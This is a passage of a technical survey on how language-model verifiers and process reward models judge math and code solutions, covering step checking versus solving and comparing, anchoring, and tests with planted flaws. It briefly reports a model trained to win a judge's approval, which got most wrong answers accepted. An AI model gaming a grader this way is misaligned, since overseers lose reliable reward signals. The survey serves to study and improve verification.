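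A model's score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones. Zheng and colleagues call this F1, although it differs from the F1 in the 1,000-solution example. A verifier that does well on only one kind of solution gets a low score. One process reward model accepted 95% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions but found the error in only 4% of the flawed ones. The harmonic mean of those figures is 7.7%, compared with an ordinary average of 49.5%.

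The score still groups flawed solutions that have wrong answers with those that have right ones. Of the 2,221 solutions with an error, 1,700 have a wrong answer and only 521 have a right one, so a verifier could score well mainly by finding errors that change the answer.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested process reward models on the 521 cases separately. Every model except the two they had developed averaged below 50%. Their average gives each of the four problem sets equal weight, although GSM8K contributes only 7 cases and Omni-MATH 259. This makes a large difference for some models. Skywork-PRM-7B found the error in only about 17% of all 521 cases, but it averages 27.8%, partly because it got 4 of the 7 GSM8K cases right.

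Combining these results with the same paper's full ProcessBench results shows whether a model finds errors less often when the answer is right. The comparison has to stay within one problem set, because half of the flawed solutions with right answers come from Omni-MATH, the hardest set. The last two columns of the table use MATH, which has 94 flawed solutions with right answers and 500 with wrong ones.

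| Process reward model | All 521 right-answer cases | MATH, right answer | MATH, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 66% | 77% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 56% | 68% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 33% | 50% | 48% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 17% | 27% | 47% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 14% | 13% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | 4% | 10% | 21% |

The first three models find errors about equally often whether the answer is right or wrong. Skywork-PRM-7B and the last model in the table find them only about half as often when the answer is right, which suggests that their step scores depend partly on the answer. The gap for Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B is small enough to be chance. The third model and the last one started from the same base model but learned from different data, one from human labels for each step and the other from labels based on whether a step tended to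 lead to the right answer.

On Omni-MATH the gap largely disappears. Skywork-PRM-7B located 13% of the errors in solutions with right answers and 14% of those in solutions with wrong answers. Both rates were so low that there was little room for a difference.

These percentages can understate how often a verifier rejects flawed derivations, because rejecting one but pointing to the wrong step counts as a failure. Skywork-PRM-7B reported an error in 58% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions. It may well have reported errors in the same share of the flawed ones, usually at the wrong step. If the test had scored only acceptance or rejection, the model could have scored several times higher on flawed derivations.

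These process reward models date from 2024 and early 2025, but some are still used for comparison. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) uses Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as its main baseline. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-PRM still has the best overall ProcessBench score among the models compared. That paper also reports the combined score, which doesn't show how a new model does on the 521 cases that matter here.

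### Finding the error and still giving a high score

A verifier can also find an error and approve the solution anyway. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, collected 224 high-school students' exam answers to 14 problems. Expert graders scored them against a rubric that gives points for particular steps. Four language models, given the reference solution and the rubric, then graded the same answers. Each model had to analyse the student's steps before giving a score.

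The best model, Qwen 3.5 Plus, matched the experts' score exactly on 37.9% of answers and was off by at least two points on 26.3%. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 33.9% and 41.1%. An unclear rubric can't explain most of this disagreement, because when a second person regraded 50 of the answers, the two human scores matched exactly 82% of the time and never differed by two points or more.

In one problem, the student had to simplify a trigonometric function, find some of its properties and prove an inequality. The student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x, and did the rest of the work on the wrong function. The experts gave the solution 2 points out of 14. Gemini 3 Pro labeled the substitution a "Major Error" and noted that the wrong function had the same minimum as the right one on the relevant interval. It still gave 11 points, mostly because the later steps followed correctly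 from the mistake.

In another case, the student checked only the first few terms of a sequence before concluding that it was geometric, and later left a term out of a sum. Gemini identified both problems but gave 10 points, while the experts gave 5. Mao and colleagues attribute the judge's mistakes in these two cases more to its scoring policy than to its ability to detect errors.

A third case looks more like judging by the answer. The student found the correct area of a triangle but left out several required steps, including the algebra that gave the side lengths. Gemini noted that this algebra was missing, inferred that the student must have done it, and gave full marks, while the experts gave 9 out of 14.

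The paper chose these examples from Gemini's largest disagreements with the experts, so they don't show how often a judge identifies an error and then excuses it. A broader review covered all 64 answers where Gemini's score differed from the experts' by at least two points. The main disagreement was over how severely to penalize a mistake in 26 answers, missing logical justification in 20, and skipped steps or unusual presentation in 18.

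The models graded machine-written solutions to the same problems more accurately than students' answers. Gemini was off by at least two points on 12.8% of the machine-written solutions and 28.7% of the students' answers. A verifier may therefore make fewer errors on model output than on student work, so testing it on one may misstate how well it grades the other.

A tester should record whether the verifier identified the error separately from whether it rejected the solution. Clearer rules about which errors are disqualifying may be enough to fix a verifier that identifies errors but still approves the solutions, but they won't help one that never identifies the errors. A tester can't tell these two failures apart if the verifier returns only a number.

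### Counting only rejections that name the error

A verifier can also reject a flawed solution for a bad reason, which makes the verifier look better than it is. For example, the rule-based program rejected the radius-2 circle solution because of the spelling "4pi". A rejection is evidence of step checking only if the verifier names the actual error.

The imperfect step checker in the opening example rejected 84 of the 120 flawed solutions that reached the right answer, a rate of 70%. If it named the real error in only 63 of them, counting only those rejections lowers the rate to 53%.

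In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both rates on newer models. Experts labelled 888 model-written proofs of university-level problems and explained what was wrong with the invalid ones. As in PRIME, the researchers favoured proofs on which a model gave differing verdicts across repeated attempts. They scored each verifier first on its verdict alone, and then on whether its explanation also matched the experts' analysis. Another language model judged whether the explanations matched, and it agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time.

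| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Across all 11 configurations, requiring the verifier to give the right reason lowered the rejection rate by 12.3 points on average. About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections had an inadequate explanation, compared with about one in thirteen of Claude Opus 4.8's. GPT-5.5 still rejected about 1.6 times as many invalid proofs as Claude for the right reason, down from almost twice as many when only the verdict counted.

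Verifiers may reject invalid proofs for the wrong reasons partly because they are too strict in general. GPT-5.5 rejected 21% of the valid proofs, and it rejected 18% of the invalid ones without an adequate reason. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were about 4% and 3%. The two rates aren't this close for every model, but a verifier that often rejects sound work will also reject some flawed work by luck. Kong and colleagues found that 94 of GPT-5.5's 95 wrongful rejections came from excessive strictness, for example about conventional omissions or notation.

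Proofs have no final answer, so these results measure how well the models check reasoning when they can't judge an answer instead. They don't show whether the same models would reject a flawed derivation that ends in the right number. The models are also one generation older than GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.

Scoring a verifier by the error it names requires deciding which error counts. ProcessBench uses the first error, because it is unclear whether a later step that follows validly from a false one is correct. A grading prompt reproduced in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) counts every step that depends on an error as incorrect. Model-written proofs often contain a harmless slip before the serious mistake, so Kong and colleagues instead had experts read the whole proof and separate fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix.

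When a flawed solution reaches the right answer, the fatal error is usually a better target than the first error. A verifier that flags a notation slip in line 2 but misses a false theorem in line 6 hasn't found what makes the derivation invalid. Using the fatal error also avoids some disputes about where a solution first goes wrong, which the physicists in the pilot described earlier often disagreed about.

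A step number alone is weak evidence that the verifier found the error. The flawed solutions in ProcessBench average between 5 and 9 steps, depending on the problem set, and many of the errors come early, so a guess will sometimes be right. A correct explanation of the error, such as "this is the formula for the circumference", is much harder to produce by luck. It also identifies the error even when two people divide the same solution into steps differently.

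If a verifier reports an error that the experts didn't list, someone should check whether it is real before denying the verifier credit for the rejection. A solution can contain several errors, and the experts may have missed some. A language model can match the verifier's explanations to the experts' labels, so that a person only has to check the unmatched ones.

In formal logic, a program can locate the error without human judgement. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) uses proofs in a simplified logical language, with a checking program that reports the first substantive error. This removes disputes about labels, but the proofs are abstract exercises in propositional and equational logic. A verifier that does well on them could still approve a wrong formula for the area of a circle, because spotting that error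 requires knowing some geometry.

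## Telling whether a verifier has solved the problem itself

A verifier can name the real error in a solution without having checked the steps in order. It may solve the problem itself, see that its answer differs from the candidate's, and then search the derivation for the mistake. Its explanation would be accurate, but it could have missed the error if the answers had matched. A tester trying to find out which procedure a verifier follows can read its written reasoning or study the pattern of its verdicts.

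### What verifiers write

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 15 language models as verifiers on problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. In the main prompt, they asked the models to identify mistakes in the candidate solution but didn't tell them to solve the problem. In the paper's case studies, the models tended to write their own solution anyway and compare the candidate solution with it.

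The researchers also wrote a prompt that has another language model read the verifier's text and decide whether the verifier produced its own full or partial solution or only inspected the candidate's. Pointing out a gap or contradiction counts as inspection, while stating what is actually true counts as solving, even if the verifier never reaches an answer. This definition is too broad to separate solving from step checking. In the radius-2 example, a verifier that says the area is πr², not 2πr, has checked one step, but the prompt would count this as solving the problem. A narrower test is whether the verifier worked out a final answer before it judged the steps.

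*RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that asks a model to criticise a solution and then correct it. The benchmark scores the critique by whether the corrected answer is right, so a model could score well by ignoring the candidate solution and solving the problem afresh. To catch this, the researchers added a check that disqualifies a critique if the model solves the problem before criticising the solution. The check also disqualifies a critique if the model finds an error but substitutes its own solution instead of repairing the faulty reasoning.

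Experts reviewed 100 critiques by hand and found that 98% complied, so the project didn't make the check a routine part of scoring. But the prompt had already told the models to comment on each step, then give a conclusion and a correction. The 98% shows that the models wrote in that order. A model that had silently worked out the answer before its first comment would also have complied.

Tang and colleagues also had graduate students assess critiques that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote of solutions to MATH problems. The verdict was right in 81% of cases, but about a third of these right verdicts (26% of all cases) came with a poor analysis. An analysis counted as poor if it missed the true error in a wrong solution, or if it reported an error in a correct solution that the critique still judged correct.

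A single transcript can mix checking the given steps with solving the problem. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prompted open-weight reasoning models to judge the steps of ProcessBench solutions. Some outputs contained no usable verdict because the model had tried to solve the problem from scratch, a tendency that the researchers think probably comes from its training.

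One problem was to evaluate the continued fraction 1 + 1/(1 + 2/(1 + 1/(1 + 2/(1 + …)))). DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B found a faulty expansion in step 6 and concluded that the solution was flawed from there on. That was enough to reject it, but the model went on to compute the fraction itself. Its algebra gave the correct value, √2, but its numerical estimate was 2.414, the value of the inner fraction that begins 1 + 2/…. It then kept trying to reconcile the two numbers without making progress.

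The same model behaved differently on a geometry problem where the candidate solution gave two angles as 45°. It doubted a claim in step 2, found the symmetry argument in step 3 unconvincing, and wasn't sure that step 4 had established the 45°. It still accepted the solution, because the solution "might have some gaps in justification but arrives at the correct answer". A calculation with coordinates shows that both angles are 90°. The model judged the answer, but it didn't use solve-and-compare in its written reasoning, because it never worked out the angles there.

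The written reasoning can even contradict the verdict. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, give three examples in which an untrained Qwen3-8B verifier marked a wrong answer as incorrect but ended its feedback by calling the answer correct. It used a different argument each time:

- On a counting problem, it multiplied 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 to get 54 and noted that this matched the candidate's 54. The right count is 48.
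- On a problem about cutting a cake into squares, it cited an unnamed "known result" that gives the candidate's answer of 6. The right answer is 12.
- On a problem about a slow watch, it raised objections to two of the candidate's steps and withdrew both. The candidate had treated 140 hours on the watch as 140 real hours. The verifier had even noted that the watch was behind the real time, but it didn't see that this made the calculation wrong.

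The counting example looks like solve-and-compare, the cake example like recall, and the watch example like step checking. Two of them end with the statement that the final answer is "actually correct", so a search for that phrase would find both answer-judging and failed step checks. Wu and Raghunathan chose the examples to illustrate incoherent feedback, so the examples don't indicate how often it occurs.

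### Coding transcripts systematically

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on rates. In its experiments, a strong model proposes an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is right. In some runs the judge reads only the proposer's defence of its answer, and in others it also reads a critic's assessment, which may agree or disagree with the proposer.

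The researchers reviewed the judges' transcripts and used a questionnaire to record whether each judge ran its own derivation, cited what the participants had said, or constructed an explanation for a wrong answer it had endorsed. The questions are meant to separate judges that verify claims from those that summarise testimony or rationalise a verdict. The table gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge verified the claims.

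| Judge | Task | Proposer's defence only | Defence and critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 88% | 91% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Code | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | Code | 67% | 53% |

The critic made the top three judges more accurate. For gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B, it changed the accuracy score by +1.4 and −0.2 points, neither distinguishable from zero. Elasky and colleagues conclude that these two judges took the critic's view as testimony instead of checking it, and gained nothing because their critics were no better than them at spotting wrong answers.

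Another possible explanation is that gpt-oss-20B's written derivations may have contributed little to its verdicts even without a critic. With a critic present, it verified in writing far less often but judged about as well as before. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The code figures also come from small samples, about 20 transcripts for each combination of verdict and true label.

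Most wrong verdicts on code came from shortcuts, while most on logic puzzles came from adopting the proposer's way of seeing the problem. But the questionnaire, like the prompt in *Variation in Verification*, is weak at distinguishing solving from checking. It counts a judge's own derivation as verification whether the judge uses it to get an answer for comparison or to recheck a particular step.

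### Why the text may not explain the verdict

Written reasoning can influence a verdict only if the model writes it before the verdict. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) used a judge that wrote its scores first. (Chenyu Zhou is not the first author of *Variation in Verification*.) The prompt told the judge to solve the problem independently, but the output format put a score for the answer first, then a score for the reasoning, and then an explanation, all within 256 tokens. The explanation therefore came too late to affect the scores. If the judge solved the problem at all, it must have done so before it wrote the output or inside the network as it read.

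Writing the reasoning before the verdict allows it to affect the verdict but doesn't guarantee that it will. A model may already be likely to give a particular verdict after reading the candidate solution, and then write a derivation that supports it. It may also solve the problem without writing anything down, so a transcript that contains only comments on steps doesn't rule out that the model solved the problem and compared answers. One way to test whether a written derivation affects the verdict is to change the derivation's result, let the verifier continue from there, and see whether the verdict changes.

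Transcripts are still useful for finding failures. The geometry transcript shows that the verifier expressed doubt about three steps and accepted the solution anyway. Transcripts are much weaker evidence that a verifier checked each step, because one that had already solved the problem could write the same text.

### Solving ability and verification accuracy

If verifiers work by solving the problem themselves, better solvers should be better verifiers. Zhou and colleagues measured each model's solving ability as the share of correct answers in 64 attempts per problem. They measured its verification accuracy as the average of the share of correct solutions it accepted and the share of incorrect ones it rejected. Averaged over all problems, verification accuracy rose almost linearly with solving ability.

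The relationship between solving and verifying depended on how hard the problems were, measured by how often the 15 models solved them. On problems of medium difficulty, the correlation was above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, verification accuracy levelled off at about 65% (guessing would give 50%), even among the better solvers. On easy problems, verification improved sharply once a model solved more than about 90% of them.

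As problems became harder, verifiers accepted a smaller share of the correct solutions, but the share of wrong ones they rejected did not consistently rise or fall. Solving the problem and comparing answers would produce this pattern, because a verifier that reaches a wrong answer will reject correct solutions but still reject most wrong ones.

Zhou and colleagues offer the same explanation. In the hard set, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake in the verifier's own solving, and about 61% did not. The 39.1% may overestimate failed solving, because the prompt for detecting mistakes covers any false mathematical or logical statement, including one made while checking a step. A step checker would probably also reject sound solutions more often on hard problems, because the steps are harder to follow.

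In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found a similar overall correlation in a larger set of models. Across 37 models and nine sets of problems, verification accuracy tended to rise with solving accuracy. However, better solvers accepted more of the wrong answers produced by themselves or other models in their family, and slightly fewer of those from other families. In general, the more closely a verifier's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted.

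Solve-and-compare and step checking can explain this result equally well. Similar models tend to make the same mistakes, so a verifier that solves the problem itself tends to reach the same wrong answer as the solver. A verifier that checks steps will approve the solver's incorrect formula if it makes the same error about that formula.

The correlation with solving ability is ambiguous for the same reason. A step checker needs much of the knowledge a solver needs, such as the formula for the area of a circle, and a more capable model is likely to be better at both tasks. Both studies also counted a solution as correct if its final answer was correct, which favours verifiers that judge answers.

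Changing the prompt didn't show whether verifiers solve the problem themselves. Zhou and colleagues repeated their tests with one prompt that required the verifier to solve the problem first and another that told it to grade the solution step by step, and the main trends stayed the same. Either the models did much the same thing under every prompt, or the trends don't depend on the procedure. The step-by-step prompt also ended by asking whether the answer was correct, so the models may still have been mostly judging answers.

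Problems that a verifier cannot solve provide a clearer test. Checking a completed Sudoku grid only requires looking at its rows, columns and boxes, which is much easier than filling it in. Lu and colleagues found that verification helped more on Sudoku, logic problems and mathematics than on factual recall, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

The same idea works with ordinary mathematics. Suppose a verifier attempts 50 problems many times without seeing a candidate solution and gets none of them right. If it judges solutions by solving the problem itself and comparing answers, it should reject almost every sound solution to those problems. If it accepts sound solutions to 40 of the 50, it must be using another method. It could be checking the steps or just being lenient, so the test also needs flawed solutions to the same problems to distinguish the two.

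### A ceiling on false acceptance

Wrong answers allow a more precise test, which Zhou derives from the definition of solve-and-compare. Suppose the verifier works out an answer S without being influenced by the candidate's answer A, and accepts only if S = A. Now consider only the problems on which A is wrong. If the verifier accepts, then S equals A, so S must be wrong too. The verifier therefore can't accept wrong answers more often than it gets those problems wrong:

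false acceptance rate ≤ 1 − solving accuracy

The true rate will usually be well below this ceiling, because the verifier must make the same mistake as the candidate, and numerical problems have many possible wrong answers. Multiple-choice questions have only a few, so accidental matches are more common.

The inequality holds for any verifier that accepts a candidate only when it matches the verifier's own answer, as long as accuracy is measured on the answers used for the comparison. Independence matters because testers usually measure solving accuracy separately, with no candidate in view. If seeing a wrong candidate makes the verifier more likely to reach the same answer (anchoring), it will solve fewer problems while judging than it did in the separate test. Its false acceptance rate can then exceed the ceiling calculated from that test.

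Zhou applied the bound to Qwen3-4B as a judge of answers to GSM8K problems. The answers came from a copy of the same model that had to respond in a format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. Training had also rewarded the copy for answers that the judge accepted. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems on its own, so if it had judged answers by solving each problem independently and comparing results, it should have accepted at most 7% of the wrong answers. With a prompt that told it to solve the problem before scoring and to reject when uncertain, it accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers on a sample of 128 problems.

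Zhou also expresses the excess as an amount of information. The excess is Δ = 0.719 − 0.07 = 0.649. The calculation then has three steps:

1. If the judge accepts only on a match, showing it a wrong answer must raise the probability that it gives that same answer by at least 0.649 on average. The total variation distance between its answers with and without the candidate in view must be at least as large. This distance is the biggest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event.
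2. Pinsker's inequality states that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, is at least twice the square of the total variation distance.
3. The average of a squared quantity is at least the square of its average. The average divergence is therefore at least 2Δ² = 2 × 0.649² ≈ 0.84 nats, or about 1.2 bits.

Zhou interprets 0.84 nats as a minimum for the mutual information between the candidate's answer and the judge's own, which is how much one answer reveals about the other when the problem is known. This interpretation needs a further assumption. If the candidate model always gives the same wrong answer to a problem and the judge always copies it, the judge is completely anchored, but the mutual information is zero because neither answer varies for that problem. Since the 93% comes from solving without a candidate, it is safer to treat 0.84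 nats as a minimum for how far showing a candidate shifts the judge's answers.

### Checking the premises

The solving accuracy in the bound must be measured on the problems where the candidate is wrong. These are often harder than average, so using accuracy on the whole test set can make the ceiling too low. This makes little difference in Zhou's sample, because about 70% of the candidate answers were wrong. Even if the 93% described the whole sample and all the judge's failures fell on problems with wrong candidates, its error rate on those problems would be 7/70, or 10%, which is far below the measured 71.9%.

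The difference would be large with a strong candidate model. If 90% of the candidate answers were right, then in the same worst case all of the judge's failures would fall among the other 10% of problems. It would fail on 7 in 10 of those, so the ceiling would be 70% instead of 7%. A tester should therefore have the verifier solve exactly the problems where it will see wrong answers.

The bound also assumes that the verifier compares answers. Zhou concludes that a judge above the ceiling must be anchored, but notes that the information estimate depends on the judge following the instruction to solve the problem first. The judge may not have followed it if the prompt kept the score at the start of the output, since that left no room to write a solution before scoring. It may have solved the problem and been drawn to the candidate's answer, or it may have scored how plausible the solution looked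 without solving anything. A careless step checker that missed 72% of the errors would produce the same number.

A rate above the ceiling therefore rules out that the verifier is solving the problem independently and comparing answers, but it doesn't show what the verifier does instead. A rate below the ceiling is even less informative, since a good step checker would also accept few wrong answers.

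The bound also applies to other published results. In *Variation in Verification*, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B on the same set of problems. If Qwen2.5-72B had solved each problem independently and compared answers, accepting 83% of Qwen3-32B's wrong solutions would have required it to fail on at least 83% of its own attempts and reach the same wrong answer as Qwen3-32B each time. That is unlikely, though possible because the set leaves out problems that any of the models always solved.

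Zhou and colleagues have a more plausible explanation. Weaker models' wrong solutions more often contain contradictions and basic errors, which a verifier can easily detect, while stronger models' wrong solutions tend to be internally consistent. If that is right, these verifiers do respond to the derivation, at least when its faults are obvious.

### Committing to an answer first

Zhou then changed the judge's procedure. In the commit-first version, the judge still saw the candidate solution but had to write "My answer:" and its own answer before comparing the two. The system accepted the candidate only if the answers matched. In the blind version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the candidate. The table compares the versions on wrong answers from the model that had learned to get the judge's approval.

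| What Qwen3-4B did as judge | Problems in the test | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Scored the candidate solution | 1,319 | 90.6% |
| Scored it after an instruction to solve the problem | 128 | 71.9% |
| Committed to an answer with the candidate in view | 128 | 1.2% |
| Solved the problem without seeing the candidate | 1,319 | 1.0% |

The commit-first judge gave the right answer 97% of the time, so a verifier can see a candidate answer and still reach the right one. The sample is so small that 1.2% is about one accepted wrong answer. Llama-3.1-8B had a similar result, accepting 3.5% of wrong answers when it committed first. The gap between its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers grew from 8 to 91 percentage points.

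The drop in false acceptance from 71.9% to 1.2% does not prove that anchoring was the cause, because the two versions differ in two ways. The commit-first version made the judge commit to an answer first, and it also accepted a candidate only on a match, whereas the original judge chose its own score. Zhou takes the drop as proof of anchoring by treating the first difference as the only one. When the judge gives the right answer 97% of the time, a wrong candidate can match its answer on at most 3% of all problems. About 70% of problems have a wrong candidate, so the matching rule alone limits false acceptance to about 4%. The drop would therefore have occurred even if the original judge had never solved the problem and so had no answer to be anchored. To isolate anchoring, an experiment would have to let the judge commit to an answer and then choose its own verdict.

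The blind version also worked as a training signal. When Zhou repeated the training with blind solving as the reward, the verifier accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. In another experiment, Gemma-3-12B wrote the answers and Qwen3-4B judged them. In the two affected runs, Qwen3-4B accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong answers when it scored them directly, but 1% or less of them when it solved the problems blind. Both versions make the verifier solve the problem and compare answers, so these gains apply to wrong answers and not to flawed derivations that reach the right one.

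Zhou's programming experiment comes closer to separating commitment from the matching rule, because correct programs can look quite different, which leaves no single answer to match. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems. The judge sketched its own algorithm before giving a verdict on a candidate, and the system chose a program that the judge approved, if there was one. Zhou measured the gap between how often the judge approved the chosen programs and how often they passed hidden tests.

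| Judge | Gap without committing | Gap after sketching an algorithm | Gap after writing a full program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.8 points | 63.7 points | 66.4 points |
| Qwen3-4B | Not reported | 30.8 points | Not reported |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8 points | 22.7 points | 23.1 points |
| Qwen3-14B | Not reported | 22.5 points | 19.7 points |

Committing first reduced the 8B judge's gap by 15 points (95% confidence interval 6 to 24), a much smaller improvement than in arithmetic. The programming problems are harder, so the judge's own solutions are less reliable, and the missing matching rule may also explain part of the difference. A full program helped the judge no more than a sketch did, so vague sketches don't seem to have held it back.

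The 1.7B judge did worse when it committed to a solution first. Most of its solutions were wrong, so it was usually comparing the candidates with a bad reference. It was also judging programs it had written itself, which makes shared mistakes more likely. The size of the 5-point increase is uncertain because repeated runs without commitment already varied by 3.6 points. An increase is what we would expect from the ceiling, though, since a verifier that fails on most problems has a high ceiling and gets little protection from solving them first.

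## Changing the steps while keeping the answer

Transcripts and solving accuracy give only indirect evidence of how a verifier reaches its verdict. A more direct test is to introduce a flaw into the derivation, keep the final answer the same, and see whether the verdict changes. The tester chooses the flaw and can compare each flawed solution with a sound solution to the same problem.

### Four versions of one solution

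The full design combines sound or flawed steps with a right or wrong final answer. For the circle of radius 2, the four versions could look like this:

| Steps | Final answer | Candidate solution | Perfect step checker | Answer matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Right | Area = πr² = π × 2² = 4π | Accepts | Accepts |
| Flawed | Right | Area = 2πr = 2π × 2 = 4π | Rejects | Accepts |
| Sound | Wrong | Area = πr² = π × 2², so the area is 6π | Rejects | Rejects |
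| Flawed | Wrong | Area = 2πr = 2π × 2, so the area is 6π | Rejects | Rejects |

Solve-and-compare gives the same verdicts as answer matching if the verifier solves the problem correctly. The telling quantity is therefore the difference between the top two rows:

contrast = acceptance rate with sound steps − acceptance rate with flawed steps, when both end in the right answer

For pure solve-and-compare, the contrast is zero however well the verifier solves problems. Suppose the verifier reaches 4π with probability p, regardless of the candidate's derivation. The sound and flawed versions both end in 4π, so it accepts each with probability p, and the contrast is p − p = 0.

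A step checker that accepts a share s of sound derivations and catches a share d of the flaws has a contrast of s − (1 − d), or s + d − 1. The contrast is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for a verifier that accepts everything. The wrong-answer versions are meant to expose verifiers that accept everything.

Suppose a verifier accepts 0.95 of the solutions with sound steps and right answers, 0.85 of those with flawed steps and right answers, and at most 0.10 of those with wrong answers. It looks strong on an ordinary test, but its contrast is only 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10. The same contrast could come from a verifier that examines every derivation but misses most flaws, or from one that checks about one solution in ten carefully and judges the rest by their answers.

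A positive contrast shows that the derivation affected the verdict, but not that the verifier found the flaw. A confusing derivation could instead lead the verifier to make a mistake in its own solution and reject for that reason. Counting only rejections that name the planted flaw excludes these cases.

The test needs a fair number of problems. Suppose 100 pairs give the rates above, with 12 solutions switching from accepted to rejected when the flaw is added and 2 switching the other way. The contrast is 0.10, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.07.

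Some published studies report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of sound solutions accepted and the share of flawed ones rejected. The contrast equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. In their physics study, Yeadon and colleagues had eight language models look for errors in the 237 solutions. On solutions with right answers, the models' mean balanced accuracy was 0.586, which gives a contrast of 0.17. The sound and flawed solutions were not matched pairs, and most of the errors did not affect the answer, so leniency may explain part of this low figure.

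Asking a judge to choose between two responses, instead of passing or failing one, removes the effect of a lenient threshold. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) includes a test of "fallacy oversight", in which a judge compares a correct response with one whose reasoning is flawed. If both responses end in the same answer, a judge that looks only at answers has no basis for choosing and should pick the sound one about half the time.

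### A wrong rule with the right numbers

In *ENGTRACE*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this test on single steps. Their benchmark generates engineering problems from templates, each with a correct worked solution. They planted one defect in each of 120 clean model-written solutions. In 60, they misstated a rule, criterion or formula without changing any digit. In the other 60, they changed one digit of an intermediate value.

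One of the misstated rules concerns the hydraulic radius of a channel, which is the water's cross-sectional area A divided by the wetted perimeter P. The original step reads R = A/P = 6.48/7.5 = 0.864 m. The edited step reads R = P/A = 6.48/7.5 = 0.864 m, which inverts the formula but keeps the correct calculation.

Four language models judged each edited step and its original separately. A defect counted as caught only if the model flagged the edited step and not the original.

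| Judge | Misstated rules caught | One-digit slips caught |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 22 of 60 | 52 of 60 |
| GPT-5 | 20 of 60 | 43 of 60 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 16 of 51 | 43 of 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 of 60 | 43 of 60 |

No judge flagged any of the original steps, so the contrast for a single step is the share of defects the judge caught. For misstated rules, it ranges from 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.37 for Grok 4.6.

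The judges did this badly even though the prompt gave them the correct worked solution. The solution may have made the task harder in one respect, because the prompt told the judges to compare the step with the correct one, and the numbers in the two steps matched. Leniency could also have lowered the scores, since a judge might reasonably take "P/A" for a misprint when the division beside it is right. The prompt offered "Other" as a label for nonsensical or badly formatted steps, and if that label counts as catching the error, the highest score rises to 33 of 60.

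Gull and colleagues also tried automatic checks that look for the correct solution's intermediate values in the candidate solution and recompute the arithmetic shown there. These checks caught none of the 60 misstated rules. Comparing intermediate values with a reference treats each value as another answer to match, so it can miss a false rule just as matching the final answer can.

### Planting a flaw without a visible break

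A planted error often contradicts the text around it. If an editor changes "3 × 4 = 12" to "3 × 4 = 13" and leaves the next line using 12, a verifier can notice the mismatch without following the argument. The engineering study's one-digit slips also disagreed with the correct solution in the prompt, which may be why the judges caught so many of them. Even with the inverted hydraulic radius, the formula doesn't match the division beside it.

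Natural coincidences often have no such break. In the radius-2 solution, every line follows from the false formula, so a verifier can catch the error only if it knows the formula is wrong. A verifier can therefore get a high contrast on a test made up of clumsy edits even if it would accept most of the flawed solutions that models really write.

As a control, the tester designs the problem around the flaw, using a value at which a correct rule and a wrong one agree. For example, a sphere's volume, (4/3)πr³, and its surface area, 4πr², both have the numerical value 36π at r = 3. A solution that uses the surface-area formula for the volume is then consistent from start to finish.

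Replacing the hydraulic-radius formula A/P with P/A can also leave the numerical answer unchanged. In a rectangular channel 4 m wide with water 2 m deep, the area A is 4 × 2 = 8 m² and the wetted perimeter P is 4 + 2 × 2 = 8 m. Both ratios equal 1, so the edited calculation matches its formula. The error shows only in the units, since P/A is in "per metre", and a problem stated without units would remove that clue.

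This method works better for false formulas than for missing arguments. To create an unjustified generalization, the tester can instead replace the proof with a few worked examples, as in the earlier n² + n case, where the solution does not contradict itself.

### Harmless edits as a control

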